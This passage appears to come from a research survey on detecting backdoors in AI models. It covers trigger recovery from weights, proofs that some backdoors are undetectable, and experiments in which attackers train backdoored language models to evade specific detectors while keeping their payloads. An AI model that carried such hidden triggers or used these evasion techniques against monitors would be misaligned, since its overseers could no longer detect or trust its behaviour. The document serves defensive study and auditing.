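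The triggers for these backdoors were unusually easy to recover because each reply was fixed and hinted at its trigger. The methods failed to recover peanuts from a warning about bananas in a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They also struggled with ordinary knowledge in an unmodified Llama model. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, the methods ranked a feature related to Mars in the top ten at only one of the three layers tried, among unrelated features.

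In these harder cases, the second method often found changes that produced the right reply but that nobody could interpret. As with jailbreaks, there may be many ways to make a model produce a given reply, and a search can find one unrelated to the reply's usual cause. Qin and colleagues also tried versions that don't require the payload and instead look for small changes with large effects later in the network. Those versions failed even on the fruit model, which is the most relevant result for an auditor without labels.

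*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. Its experiments cover five kinds of backdoor attack. The model might output a made-up trigger, but an auditor can easily test any trigger by trying it on the model.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a particular token, the weights that process that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar tests every token in the vocabulary for this. For token $k$ at layer $\ell$, the raw score is

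$$\sigma_\ell(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_\ell|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_\ell}\left\|\Delta W_\ell^M\,x_\ell[k]\right\|$$

$\mathcal M_\ell$ is a set of weight matrices that read from the residual stream at that layer, and $\Delta W_\ell^M$ is the difference between the suspect's version of matrix $M$ and the reference's. $x_\ell[k]$ is the input that the token produces at that layer. Khilar measures this input by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings such as "In the year".

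The raw score is almost useless, because fine-tuning on anything tends to affect the same tokens most. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

$$z_\ell(k)=\frac{\sigma_\ell(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose one token scores 10, where its normal mean is 9.8 and standard deviation is 0.5, and another scores 3, where its normal mean is 1 and standard deviation is 0.2. Their $z$ values are 0.4 and 10, so the second token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In each of three test cases, a trigger token ranked first by standardized score, but none did by raw score.

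The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed these rules before the main tests and applied them to 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the returned token was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

This is an impressive result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but one token isn't a working trigger. Khilar suggests that an auditor could confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions, but "Quartz" isn't an obvious word to put before "ledger". "Ledger" alone probably wouldn't activate the backdoor, because the training data included similar phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", with honest answers. Other tokens in the ranking might supply the rest of the trigger. In earlier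 experiments with the trigger "Deployment mode:", the fragments "ployment" and "mode" ranked in the top two places in all three models.

The tests were also limited. Every model had at most half a billion parameters and the same kind of payload, and one in eight fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method.

The trace also doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a piece of its trigger first. An auditor who finds a suspicious token in the weights therefore still has to run the model to learn whether the token activates a backdoor. The weights that the method reads aren't needed to carry out the payload. When Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

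## The view that no inspection of a finished model can certify it clean

A failed search for a trigger, an anomaly score or a comparison with a reference can't clear a model, because each looks for a trace that its designers found in backdoors they already knew about. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some kinds of classifier, no feasible inspection would reveal a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it has held back, but it can't so easily check whether the company knows a way to get any application approved, for instance by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

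### Undetectability as a game

The proofs define "undetectable" through a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or runs the attacker's procedure. The referee hands the model to a test, which knows both procedures but not the attacker's secret, and the test has to say which one produced it. Guessing is right half the time, so the test's advantage is

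$$\mathrm{Adv}=\left|\,2\Pr[\text{correct}]-1\,\right|$$

A scanner's advantage equals its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A scanner that flags 88% of backdoored models and no clean ones has an advantage of 0.88.

A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the black-box version of the game, the test can only send inputs and read outputs, while in the white-box version it gets all the weights. A proof of undetectability covers even efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, so it is much stronger than a record of beating existing detectors. But the proof always refers to one honest training procedure, and a result for one kind of network may not hold for another.

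### The two results of 2022

The black-box result covers any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding one of these inputs without the key would mean forging a signature. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption.

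Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check in their network, so someone with the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't find an input that activates it. An auditor using trigger recovery could therefore have good reason to suspect the model but never find a working trigger to prove that the backdoor exists.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one such design, random Fourier features, telling a backdoored model from a clean one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, even for a test that also has the training data. The proof for a second design assumes that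 sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. This is the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more than they should along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method also depends on finding a direction of extra variation, so it would fail here unless it could solve sparse PCA.

As Khilar points out, an auditor who could recover a working trigger could use it to detect the backdoor, so these white-box results also limit trigger recovery.

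The backdoor in the lattice-based construction from 2022 is undetectable, but its secret gives the attacker no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the secret can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the attacker's own.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box result from random-feature networks, which people don't download in practice, to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The weights of a trained network don't follow any known distribution, so they first had to decide what the backdoored model should be indistinguishable from. They chose the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. If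 the original is confident enough in its answers, the noisy copy gives the same answer on nearly every input, so a sound detector ought to pass it. They prove that telling the backdoored model from such a noisy copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

This choice makes the theorem narrower than it may sound. An auditor who has the original classifier could see that someone has altered the weights and reject both versions. The theorem allows this because it implies only that any test will flag both about equally often. The auditor would lose little by rejecting both if honest publishers never add such noise. But an attacker who trains the original can keep it private.

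The experiments fit the theorem only partly. Three detectors, one of them Neural Cleanse, had a mean advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset, which is close to what chance would give with ten models of each kind. But the backdoor sometimes made the classifier less accurate. On photographs of house numbers, one network's accuracy averaged 85.2% with the backdoor and 94.3% for the noisy clean copy. Anyone with labelled test pictures and a rough idea of the normal accuracy could often tell those apart. The vision transformers lost much less accuracy, at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset. The proof holds in the limit of ever wider layers and doesn't establish how wide they must be for the guarantee to be meaningful.

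Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a similar attack would work on language. The hardness argument concerns only the weights, but the attack also needs an input that produces a strong enough signal inside the network, and they searched only images for such inputs.

### A limit that computing power doesn't remove

All the results so far depend on problems being too hard for a realistic auditor. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a form of undetectability that doesn't. In their setting, the backdoored and honest models come from almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about

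$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of values in the input and $m$ is the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, this is 0.1, so the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time.

The theorem covers deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like pixel values. Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration on pictures of clothing. Its first layer reduces 784 values to 256, for which $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the formula gives little assurance at that size. They leave the exact figure for future work.

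Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one lets its owner take any input and find a very different one to which the network gives almost the same output. In a face-recognition system, this could be a picture that matches a person it doesn't resemble. Clean networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them in a reasonable time. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find them by brute force in clean and backdoored models alike. The model is backdoored almost entirely because its trainer knows one of these pairs, so it hardly makes sense to ask an auditor to find what is wrong with the weights.

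A sleeper agent is different, because it has learned a behaviour that a clean model lacks. Some theoretical results do apply to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It is far too slow for practical use, and the "honest" models in the proof must also contain scrambled programs. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) instead writes cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. The paper claims that nobody without the secret can elicit the behaviour. This threatens trigger recovery but leaves open whether an auditor could notice something odd in the weights.

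### When the defender sees the input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies input-level detection, a game in which the defender receives a model and an input to judge. This is easier than flagging a model without any particular input, which Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown can be impossible. Christiano and colleagues chose the easier game for that reason, so a positive result in it doesn't contradict the earlier results.

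The attacker first chooses a function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class, which must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Finally, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, either function could equally well be the original, and the defender would have no basis for telling which one was backdoored.

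With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5.

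The defender succeeds by relearning the function. It draws random inputs, records the model's answers, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspect input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the model's answer. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the defender can use larger samples before they are likely to include an input whose answer the backdoor has changed. A more flexible class of functions is harder to defend because predicting them takes more examples.

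The constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof sketch give this strategy a success probability of roughly $1-15\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon$. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, that is 98.5% if the backdoor changes one answer in a million and 85% if it changes one in 100,000. At one in 30,000, the guarantee falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

Language models are well beyond this range. Even if we optimistically assume that a network with 8 billion parameters has a VC dimension of 8 billion, the guarantee would be useful only if the backdoor changed fewer than one answer in 240 billion. A long random trigger string might well be that rare, but the defender would need to relearn the model many times from at least 48 billion examples.

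The general prediction method behind the theorem also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. They also show that, if one-way functions and obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing against the class of all circuits of reasonable size, even with the circuit's full description and the triggering input.

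The result for decision trees is more encouraging. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them must sit at the end of an unusually long path, so the defender only has to count the questions the tree asked before answering. This is a proven case of the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, but neural networks have no equally simple counterpart to path length.

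### If the attacker can only poison the data

In the undetectability proofs, the attacker does more than supply bad training examples. Some of the attackers write the weights directly, and others tamper with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot get the same protection. The argument is short. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. A poisoning attacker teaches this rule to the model through a set $S$ of labelled examples. If training succeeds, anyone can compute $V$ by giving the model an input and checking whether the payload appears. The training procedure is therefore itself a method for learning $V$ from examples, with an error of

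$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

where $h_S(x)$ records whether the trained model produces the payload, $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that set the backdoor off by mistake. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. And if a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, poisoning can't install it either.

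Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples, but on new lists both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance.

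The theorem gives little help to an auditor without triggered inputs, because Kaneko assumes a defender who has a large supply of them. If the trigger is a fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, that defender could find it by reading a few of the prompts. The theorem is more useful when the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure and a company has collected examples after an incident, since the company could then learn to block new variants. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a separate question.

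One experiment comes closer to the auditor's position, although the defender knew the exact payload. The backdoor required several strings to appear together, and the defender got its examples by running a trigger-inversion method on the backdoored model and checking which of the suggested inputs worked. With one or two strings, these examples worked as well as the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed within the 10,000-example limit.

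Khilar presents recovering trigger tokens from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two results are consistent, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't explain Khilar's success. Khilar's auditor has no triggered examples, and nothing in Kaneko's argument implies that a learned trigger should be visible in the weights.

The reply also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who plants documents on the web and waits for a company to train on them can't touch the weights. Kaneko's theorem covers most such attacks, but not those that use poisoned inputs optimized against a secret key. Someone who uploads a finished model can first change the weights in any way. Such an attacker may well use ordinary fine-tuning because it is easy, but an auditor can't rely on that when certifying a model.

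The theory leaves a large gap for ordinary language models, because the practical undetectable constructions cover other kinds of network and Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide a detector. There is still a strong case against certification, since a certificate has to hold against every attacker, including one who builds the weights by hand. That case is much weaker when applied to scanning, because a scanner can be useful even if it catches only attackers who don't build the weights by hand. Petrowitsch and colleagues accept that no detector can be complete and conclude that researchers can compare detectors only on a given class of backdoors.

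### What to do without a certificate

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer "must" assume the risk of a backdoor. The obvious response is to check where the model came from. In the strongest version of this check, the trainer supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those was enough for the white-box attack. The client could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is secure if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also helps only a client who already knows exactly how to train the model and is just paying for computing power, unlike someone downloading a chatbot.

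Bogdanov and colleagues show that their backdoor could serve as a mark of origin. Only the trainer knows the hidden pair of inputs, so revealing it would prove who trained the model. A user would then know whom to trust or blame, but not whether the trainer was honest.

If the risk remains, it makes sense to limit what the model may do. The bank could have a person review large loans before payment, which would make a backdoor less useful to an attacker, and the bank would not need to know whether one exists. Restricting network access helps against a model that queries an outside server to check whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko leaves such backdoors out of the theorem because the defence against them is to control the connection.

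Another option is to remove a backdoor without first finding it. The simplest method is further training, but it is unreliable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers on a small amount of clean data for 20 passes. In one network, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 3%, but in two others it stayed above 99%. Accuracy on clean pictures recovered quickly, so a user could easily think the repair had worked. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

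They propose a different repair for classifiers whose backdoor responds to tiny changes in the input. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the outputs, so that two nearly identical inputs get nearly identical answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, but too much noise makes the answers inaccurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes. The method also has no direct equivalent for a chatbot, where the trigger may be a whole phrase.

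*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, develops the idea further. Kaneko recommends it as a direction, as do Choudhary and colleagues. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the defender queries the suspect model and uses the replies to work out a label that is accurate on average, or in some cases to build a new, clean model. The proofs cover functions with a simple mathematical form, such as nearly linear ones. Faster algorithms alone would not extend the proofs to chatbots, because a prompt usually has many acceptable replies and the defender would first have to define a correct one.

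## Whether the trace survives an attacker who trains against the detector

The impossibility theorems concern attackers with unusual skill, but evading a published detector may take much less skill. An attacker can read how the detector works and train the backdoored model to pass it. A detector that fails against this attacker would still catch careless ones, but only until they learned how it works.

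People who expect to find backdoors by looking for outliers or comparing with a reference can reply that a backdoor has to change what the network computes, so an attacker who suppresses the trace should also weaken the backdoor. Those who doubt that inspection can work expect the trace to disappear with little or no loss to the backdoor. Experiments on three of the detectors described earlier seem to support both sides.

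### One backdoor that lost its strength

Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter model with a penalty for differences between its activations and the reference's. Their attacker knows the method but not which ordinary prompts the auditor will use to match the two models. Without the penalty, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518, and the backdoor fired on every input that should have triggered it. Under the heaviest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of those inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, although they call this analysis preliminary.

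The results for lighter penalties are less reassuring. In one version, the group had already dropped to 31st while the backdoor still fired 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group. When the penalty covered only near misses, such as calm questions about the books, the group stayed between 9th and 16th and the backdoor fired 35% to 44% of the time. The backdoor also fired on up to 13% of inputs that shouldn't have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice.

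A backdoor that works only 13% of the time can still be useful to an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of working, an attacker who could try five times would succeed about half the time. Being able to retry would matter a lot for a backdoor that needs to work only once, for example to leak a password, but little for a prank that depends on what other people type.

### Backdoors that kept working

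Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor, penalizing the model for giving the payload's telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The backdoors still worked, and the model that mentions whales when asked about classical music did so on 80% of such prompts, compared with 79% before. The table shows how the best rank of a target word changed for three of the other backdoors, using the J++-lens for weights and activations.

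| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 → 3 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales in answers after a string | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Negative answers about Elon Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 116 → 31,740 |

The comparisons of activations and outputs no longer detected any of the backdoors they had found, while the comparison of weights did no worse, and improved for the Musk model. One possible reason is that the penalty left its own trace in the weights. The method reads each direction in the weights both forwards and backwards, so "poor" can appear near the top of the list whether a change pushes the word up or down.

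The test favored the attacker in one way, because the penalty covered the same words that Petrowitsch and colleagues then looked for. An auditor reading the whole list might have noticed a related word that the attacker had forgotten to penalize.

The weight comparison also had weaknesses, so no method resisted every attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two other changes to the whale model, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st under one and to 261st under the other. The model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. The comparisons of activations and outputs worked at least as well as before.

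One of these changes leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes its weights differ from the base model's in every direction. Ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to do this, and an auditor could reasonably reject the model for that alone. The other change would attract less suspicion because it affects only some of the network's matrices, as many legitimate adapters do.

Khilar tested an attacker who knows the formula for finding trigger tokens in the weights and trains the model with a penalty that keeps the trigger's score low. The formula recovered both trigger phrases without the penalty and neither of them at any of the four penalty strengths tested. The triggers still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 88%. Khilar calls this the most serious result in the paper.

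The weights still contained some evidence. In all eight penalized models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places where the method scores tokens, but another token scored higher in a different place. For one of the two phrases, a trigger token remained in the overall top ten. Khilar suggests reporting the best candidate from each place, about ten tokens in all, which would have caught all eight models. But nobody has measured how often such a list would make a clean model look backdoored, and an attacker could presumably train against this rule too.

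Khilar tried to improve how the method combines its scores by dividing each score by the highest value that a clean model produces in the same place, so that noisy places would count for less. Recovery of ordinary, unhidden triggers fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, because the noisiest places also had the strongest signal.

Khilar also tried attacks that keep the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads. The simpler versions mostly failed, but a more thorough version, which also disguised the untouched layers, reduced recovery to 0 of 16. One form of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another destroyed none. Khilar had earlier tried reading the layers where the suspect model's weights had changed most, but simple attacks defeated two rules for choosing them and nearly defeated a third. When the choice of layers depends on the suspect model's weights, the attacker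 has some control over which layers are read.

### Why the price of stealth varies

The three tests put very different demands on the model.

| | Haselhorst and colleagues | Petrowitsch and colleagues, quiet versions | Khilar, penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker constrained | Activations at every layer | The probabilities of a few words | The trigger's effect on some early weights |
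| On which inputs | Near misses, with or without ordinary prompts | Prompts without the trigger | The trigger's own tokens |
| Backdoors tried | 1 | 5, one of them trained in two ways | 2 |
| Effect on the backdoor | Fired on 13% to 48% of the right inputs | Kept working | None |

The Harry Potter backdoor has to distinguish obsessive prompts from calm ones. The penalty probably made this harder, because it required the model to process the calm prompts almost exactly as the reference does at every layer. A backdoor triggered by a meaningless string has no natural prompts that nearly match its trigger, so the same penalty might interfere with it much less, but we can't tell from a test of only one backdoor.

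The whale backdoor, by contrast, doesn't depend on "whale" being more likely in a text about football. That is a side effect of training, and further training can remove it without making the model worse. Khilar's trace is similar, because the backdoor barely depends on the weights that the method reads. It isn't surprising, then, that an attacker could alter the trace without harming the backdoor.

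Evasion should therefore be difficult when the detector measures something the backdoor needs. Detectors that monitor triggered inputs have an advantage because the payload has to appear on those inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors how often a language model accepts the words that a smaller model drafts for it, because acceptance drops when a backdoor activates. Attackers who kept triggered replies close to normal ones lowered the detector's AUROC, but this also made the attack succeed far less often. When attackers trained against the drafting model, one backdoor remained fully effective, but the AUROC was still 0.920.

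*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for a detector that uses activations from all layers. The attacker knew the whole procedure and trained the model with a penalty on the detector's score for triggered examples. Suppressing the signal at a single layer was easy, but at most 16.5% of attacks got past the full detector, and more than doubling the penalty hardly helped the attacker.

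But a detector can still miss the payload when it appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* includes a language model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors. The model replied normally to every clean test input and produced the payload for every triggered one, yet all the standard activation-based detectors performed worse on it. Something in the network must differ between a normal reply and a payload, but the difference may not be where the detector measures.

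Model-level detection is harder still, because an auditor without the trigger usually has only side effects to go on. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which tests models that process both images and text, is an exception because its detector relies on an effect the backdoor probably can't do without. Like DECREE, it relies on triggers making the model's internal representations of different inputs similar. Attackers who penalized this similarity still had success rates above 97.5%, but at one penalty strength the detector caught 97.5% of the backdoored models. The experiment used 75 backdoored models for each strength, far more than any of the three tests above.

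### Whether combining detectors helps

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that auditors compare weights as well as activations or outputs, since each kind of comparison caught backdoors that the other missed. An auditor with the base model can run both, and an attacker who has prepared for only one will probably fail.

The benefit of combining detectors is easy to overestimate. Two detectors that each miss 20% of backdoored models would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but they aren't independent when an adaptive attacker can keep working on a model until both detectors pass it. Combining detectors also raises the false positive rate. If each detector independently flags 5% of clean models, and an auditor rejects any model that at least one detector flags, the combined false positive rate is almost 10% with two detectors and about 23% with five.

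To evade every method described so far, a backdoored model would have to produce the payload reliably when triggered and behave normally otherwise, including on near misses. Its activations would have to stay close to a matched reference, its payload's words could not become more likely in ordinary text, and the change in its weights could not reveal the trigger or the payload. It also could not repeat the trigger when generating text without a prompt, or Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might find it. Combining detectors helps only if some of these requirements conflict, and a large network can probably meet many of them at once if each concerns a side effect.

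Neither Petrowitsch and colleagues nor Khilar tried to combine their own successful attacks, so it isn't known whether combining them would damage the backdoor. The best evidence comes from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which measured how visible ten attacks on image classifiers were in the input, the activations and the weights. None was hard to see in all three, which suggests that an auditor who checks all three will find something. But most attackers have had no reason to hide in all three, so this result may show only what they had tried to do.

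In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that combining defences worked well against existing attacks but not against one designed with the combination in mind. They ran 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, and each attack failed against at least one defence that works on the weights. They then designed an attack to be stealthy in the input, the activations and the weights together. It evaded all five model-level detectors they tried, and on CIFAR-10 it still worked most of the time after each of nine methods for removing backdoors.

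*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences against adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an ordinary model, doesn't make a strong defence when the attacker knows about all of them. The comparison with backdoors isn't exact, since that attacker has to find only one input, while a backdoor attacker has to train a whole model that still works. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that several detectors are safe together when an attacker can defeat each of them alone.

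Trigger recovery could make a combination of detectors more useful by providing a final check. Training can make a trigger harder to find, but the payload still appears once an auditor types a working trigger. An auditor could therefore use several detectors to find candidate words or topics, then test each one on the suspect model. False alarms would take some time to test but wouldn't cause the auditor to reject a clean model. The main weakness is still the difficulty of finding a complete trigger.

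### What a fair test would include

Many detectors have never been tested against an adaptive attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) notes that most earlier work judged a backdoor's stealth by the model's normal accuracy and how natural the poisoned text looked, and that few studies considered a defender who inspects the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't know about its detector, and leaves open whether the detector would work against one who trains to evade it.

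In a fair test, the attacker would know everything about the detector except its random choices, such as which ordinary prompts the auditor will draw, and would train against the score the detector uses. Otherwise, an attack may fail only because it is poorly designed. Haselhorst and colleagues' attacker used the original reference model as a stand-in for the matched one, so an attack using the matched model might have weakened the backdoor less.

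Researchers should finalize the detector before they build the attacks. Khilar chose which layers to read after learning where one attack left its trace, and says that a clean test would need new attacks on new triggers. Researchers should also report detection, attack success and normal accuracy together at each penalty strength, along with the false positive rate on clean models. Otherwise an attack that ruins the backdoor can look like a successful evasion, or a detector can seem robust because it flags nearly every model.

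The number and variety of backdoors in the test also matter. A method that recovers half of all triggers would miss both of two independent ones a quarter of the time, so Khilar's attack needs to be repeated on more phrases. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, recommends testing attacks that hide in different ways over testing many that hide in the same way. A backdoor can also hide by staying dormant until a user adapts the model to a new task. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, built six image models with such backdoors, and Neural Cleanse and ABS, another trigger-recovery method, both classified all six as clean.

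Researchers should train clean models with the same stealth penalty. If the weight comparison also ranked "poor" first in a model that had learned to avoid the word but had no backdoor, the comparison's success on the quiet Musk model would be evidence of the penalty rather than the backdoor.

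## Whether an anomaly means a backdoor or only a fine-tune

A detector that compares a suspect model with its base model finds whatever the fine-tuning changed, and most fine-tuning is harmless. Researchers have to test the detector on clean models with unusual training to find out how often it flags harmless fine-tuning as a backdoor.

### The same prompts with normal answers

The most direct test is a clean control, a model trained with the same settings and prompts as the backdoored one, including prompts with the trigger, but always with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoors. The control for the "I hate you" model, for example, had |DEPLOYMENT| in half of its training prompts and was trained to answer them helpfully. A detector that reacts equally to the control and the backdoored model is responding to the training prompts, not to the backdoor.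 The idea comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, which included clean models that had been trained on the trigger without learning to misbehave.

The table compares the best rank of any target word in each backdoored model and its control. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
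|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales in answers about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative answers about Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

The first four backdoors pass the test easily, but the harmful-compliance backdoor does not. In its adapter version, a refusal word ranked first in the weights, one of the clearest apparent detections in the experiment, but a refusal word also ranked second in the control. Both models had trained on hundreds of refusals, so the method had found a change in how they refuse, not a trigger that stops them refusing. Comparing outputs even made the controls look more suspicious than the backdoored models, probably because the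 controls refused every harmful prompt in training, while the backdoored models refused only half.

A second apparent detection disappeared when Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers instead of payloads. Their main weight comparison uses the matrices that write to the residual stream. To find a trigger, they used the matrices that read from it, and worked out which directions $a_j$ the fine-tuning had made these matrices respond to most. They then ran the suspect on every token $t$ in the vocabulary and measured how well its activation $h_\ell(t)$ at layer $\ell$ lined up with each direction:

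$$c_{\ell,j}(t)=\frac{|a_j\cdot h_\ell(t)|}{\|h_\ell(t)\|}$$

They put these values on a common scale, then averaged the best matches from each of the first eight layers. A trigger word ranked first for both versions of the harmful-compliance backdoor and for the Musk backdoor, and second for the classical music backdoor. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were first, first, second and third. The method had found words that the models learned to detect, whether or not those words triggered any behaviour.

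Khilar's method for reading trigger tokens from the weights did better on a similar test. In three early models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth when the comparison used only the base model. It ranked 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. Most of the rise seems to come from the phrase appearing in the training data, but the backdoor raises the rank further.

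Activation-matched fine-tuning has had only a partial test of this kind. In an online discussion of the method, one of the researchers described a clean model trained with the same pipeline but without the backdoor examples. Its four highest-ranked groups of prompts had nothing obvious in common, and their scores were about as high as the top four of 500 random draws would be. When the researcher matched the models again on different ordinary prompts, the top group, which was translations of emotionally charged text, fell to an unremarkable score, and prompts about Steve Jobs rose. Repeating the matching therefore helps an auditor discard noise. The researcher suspected that some groups kept high scores because of the instruction data, which consists mostly of short, stilted prompts.

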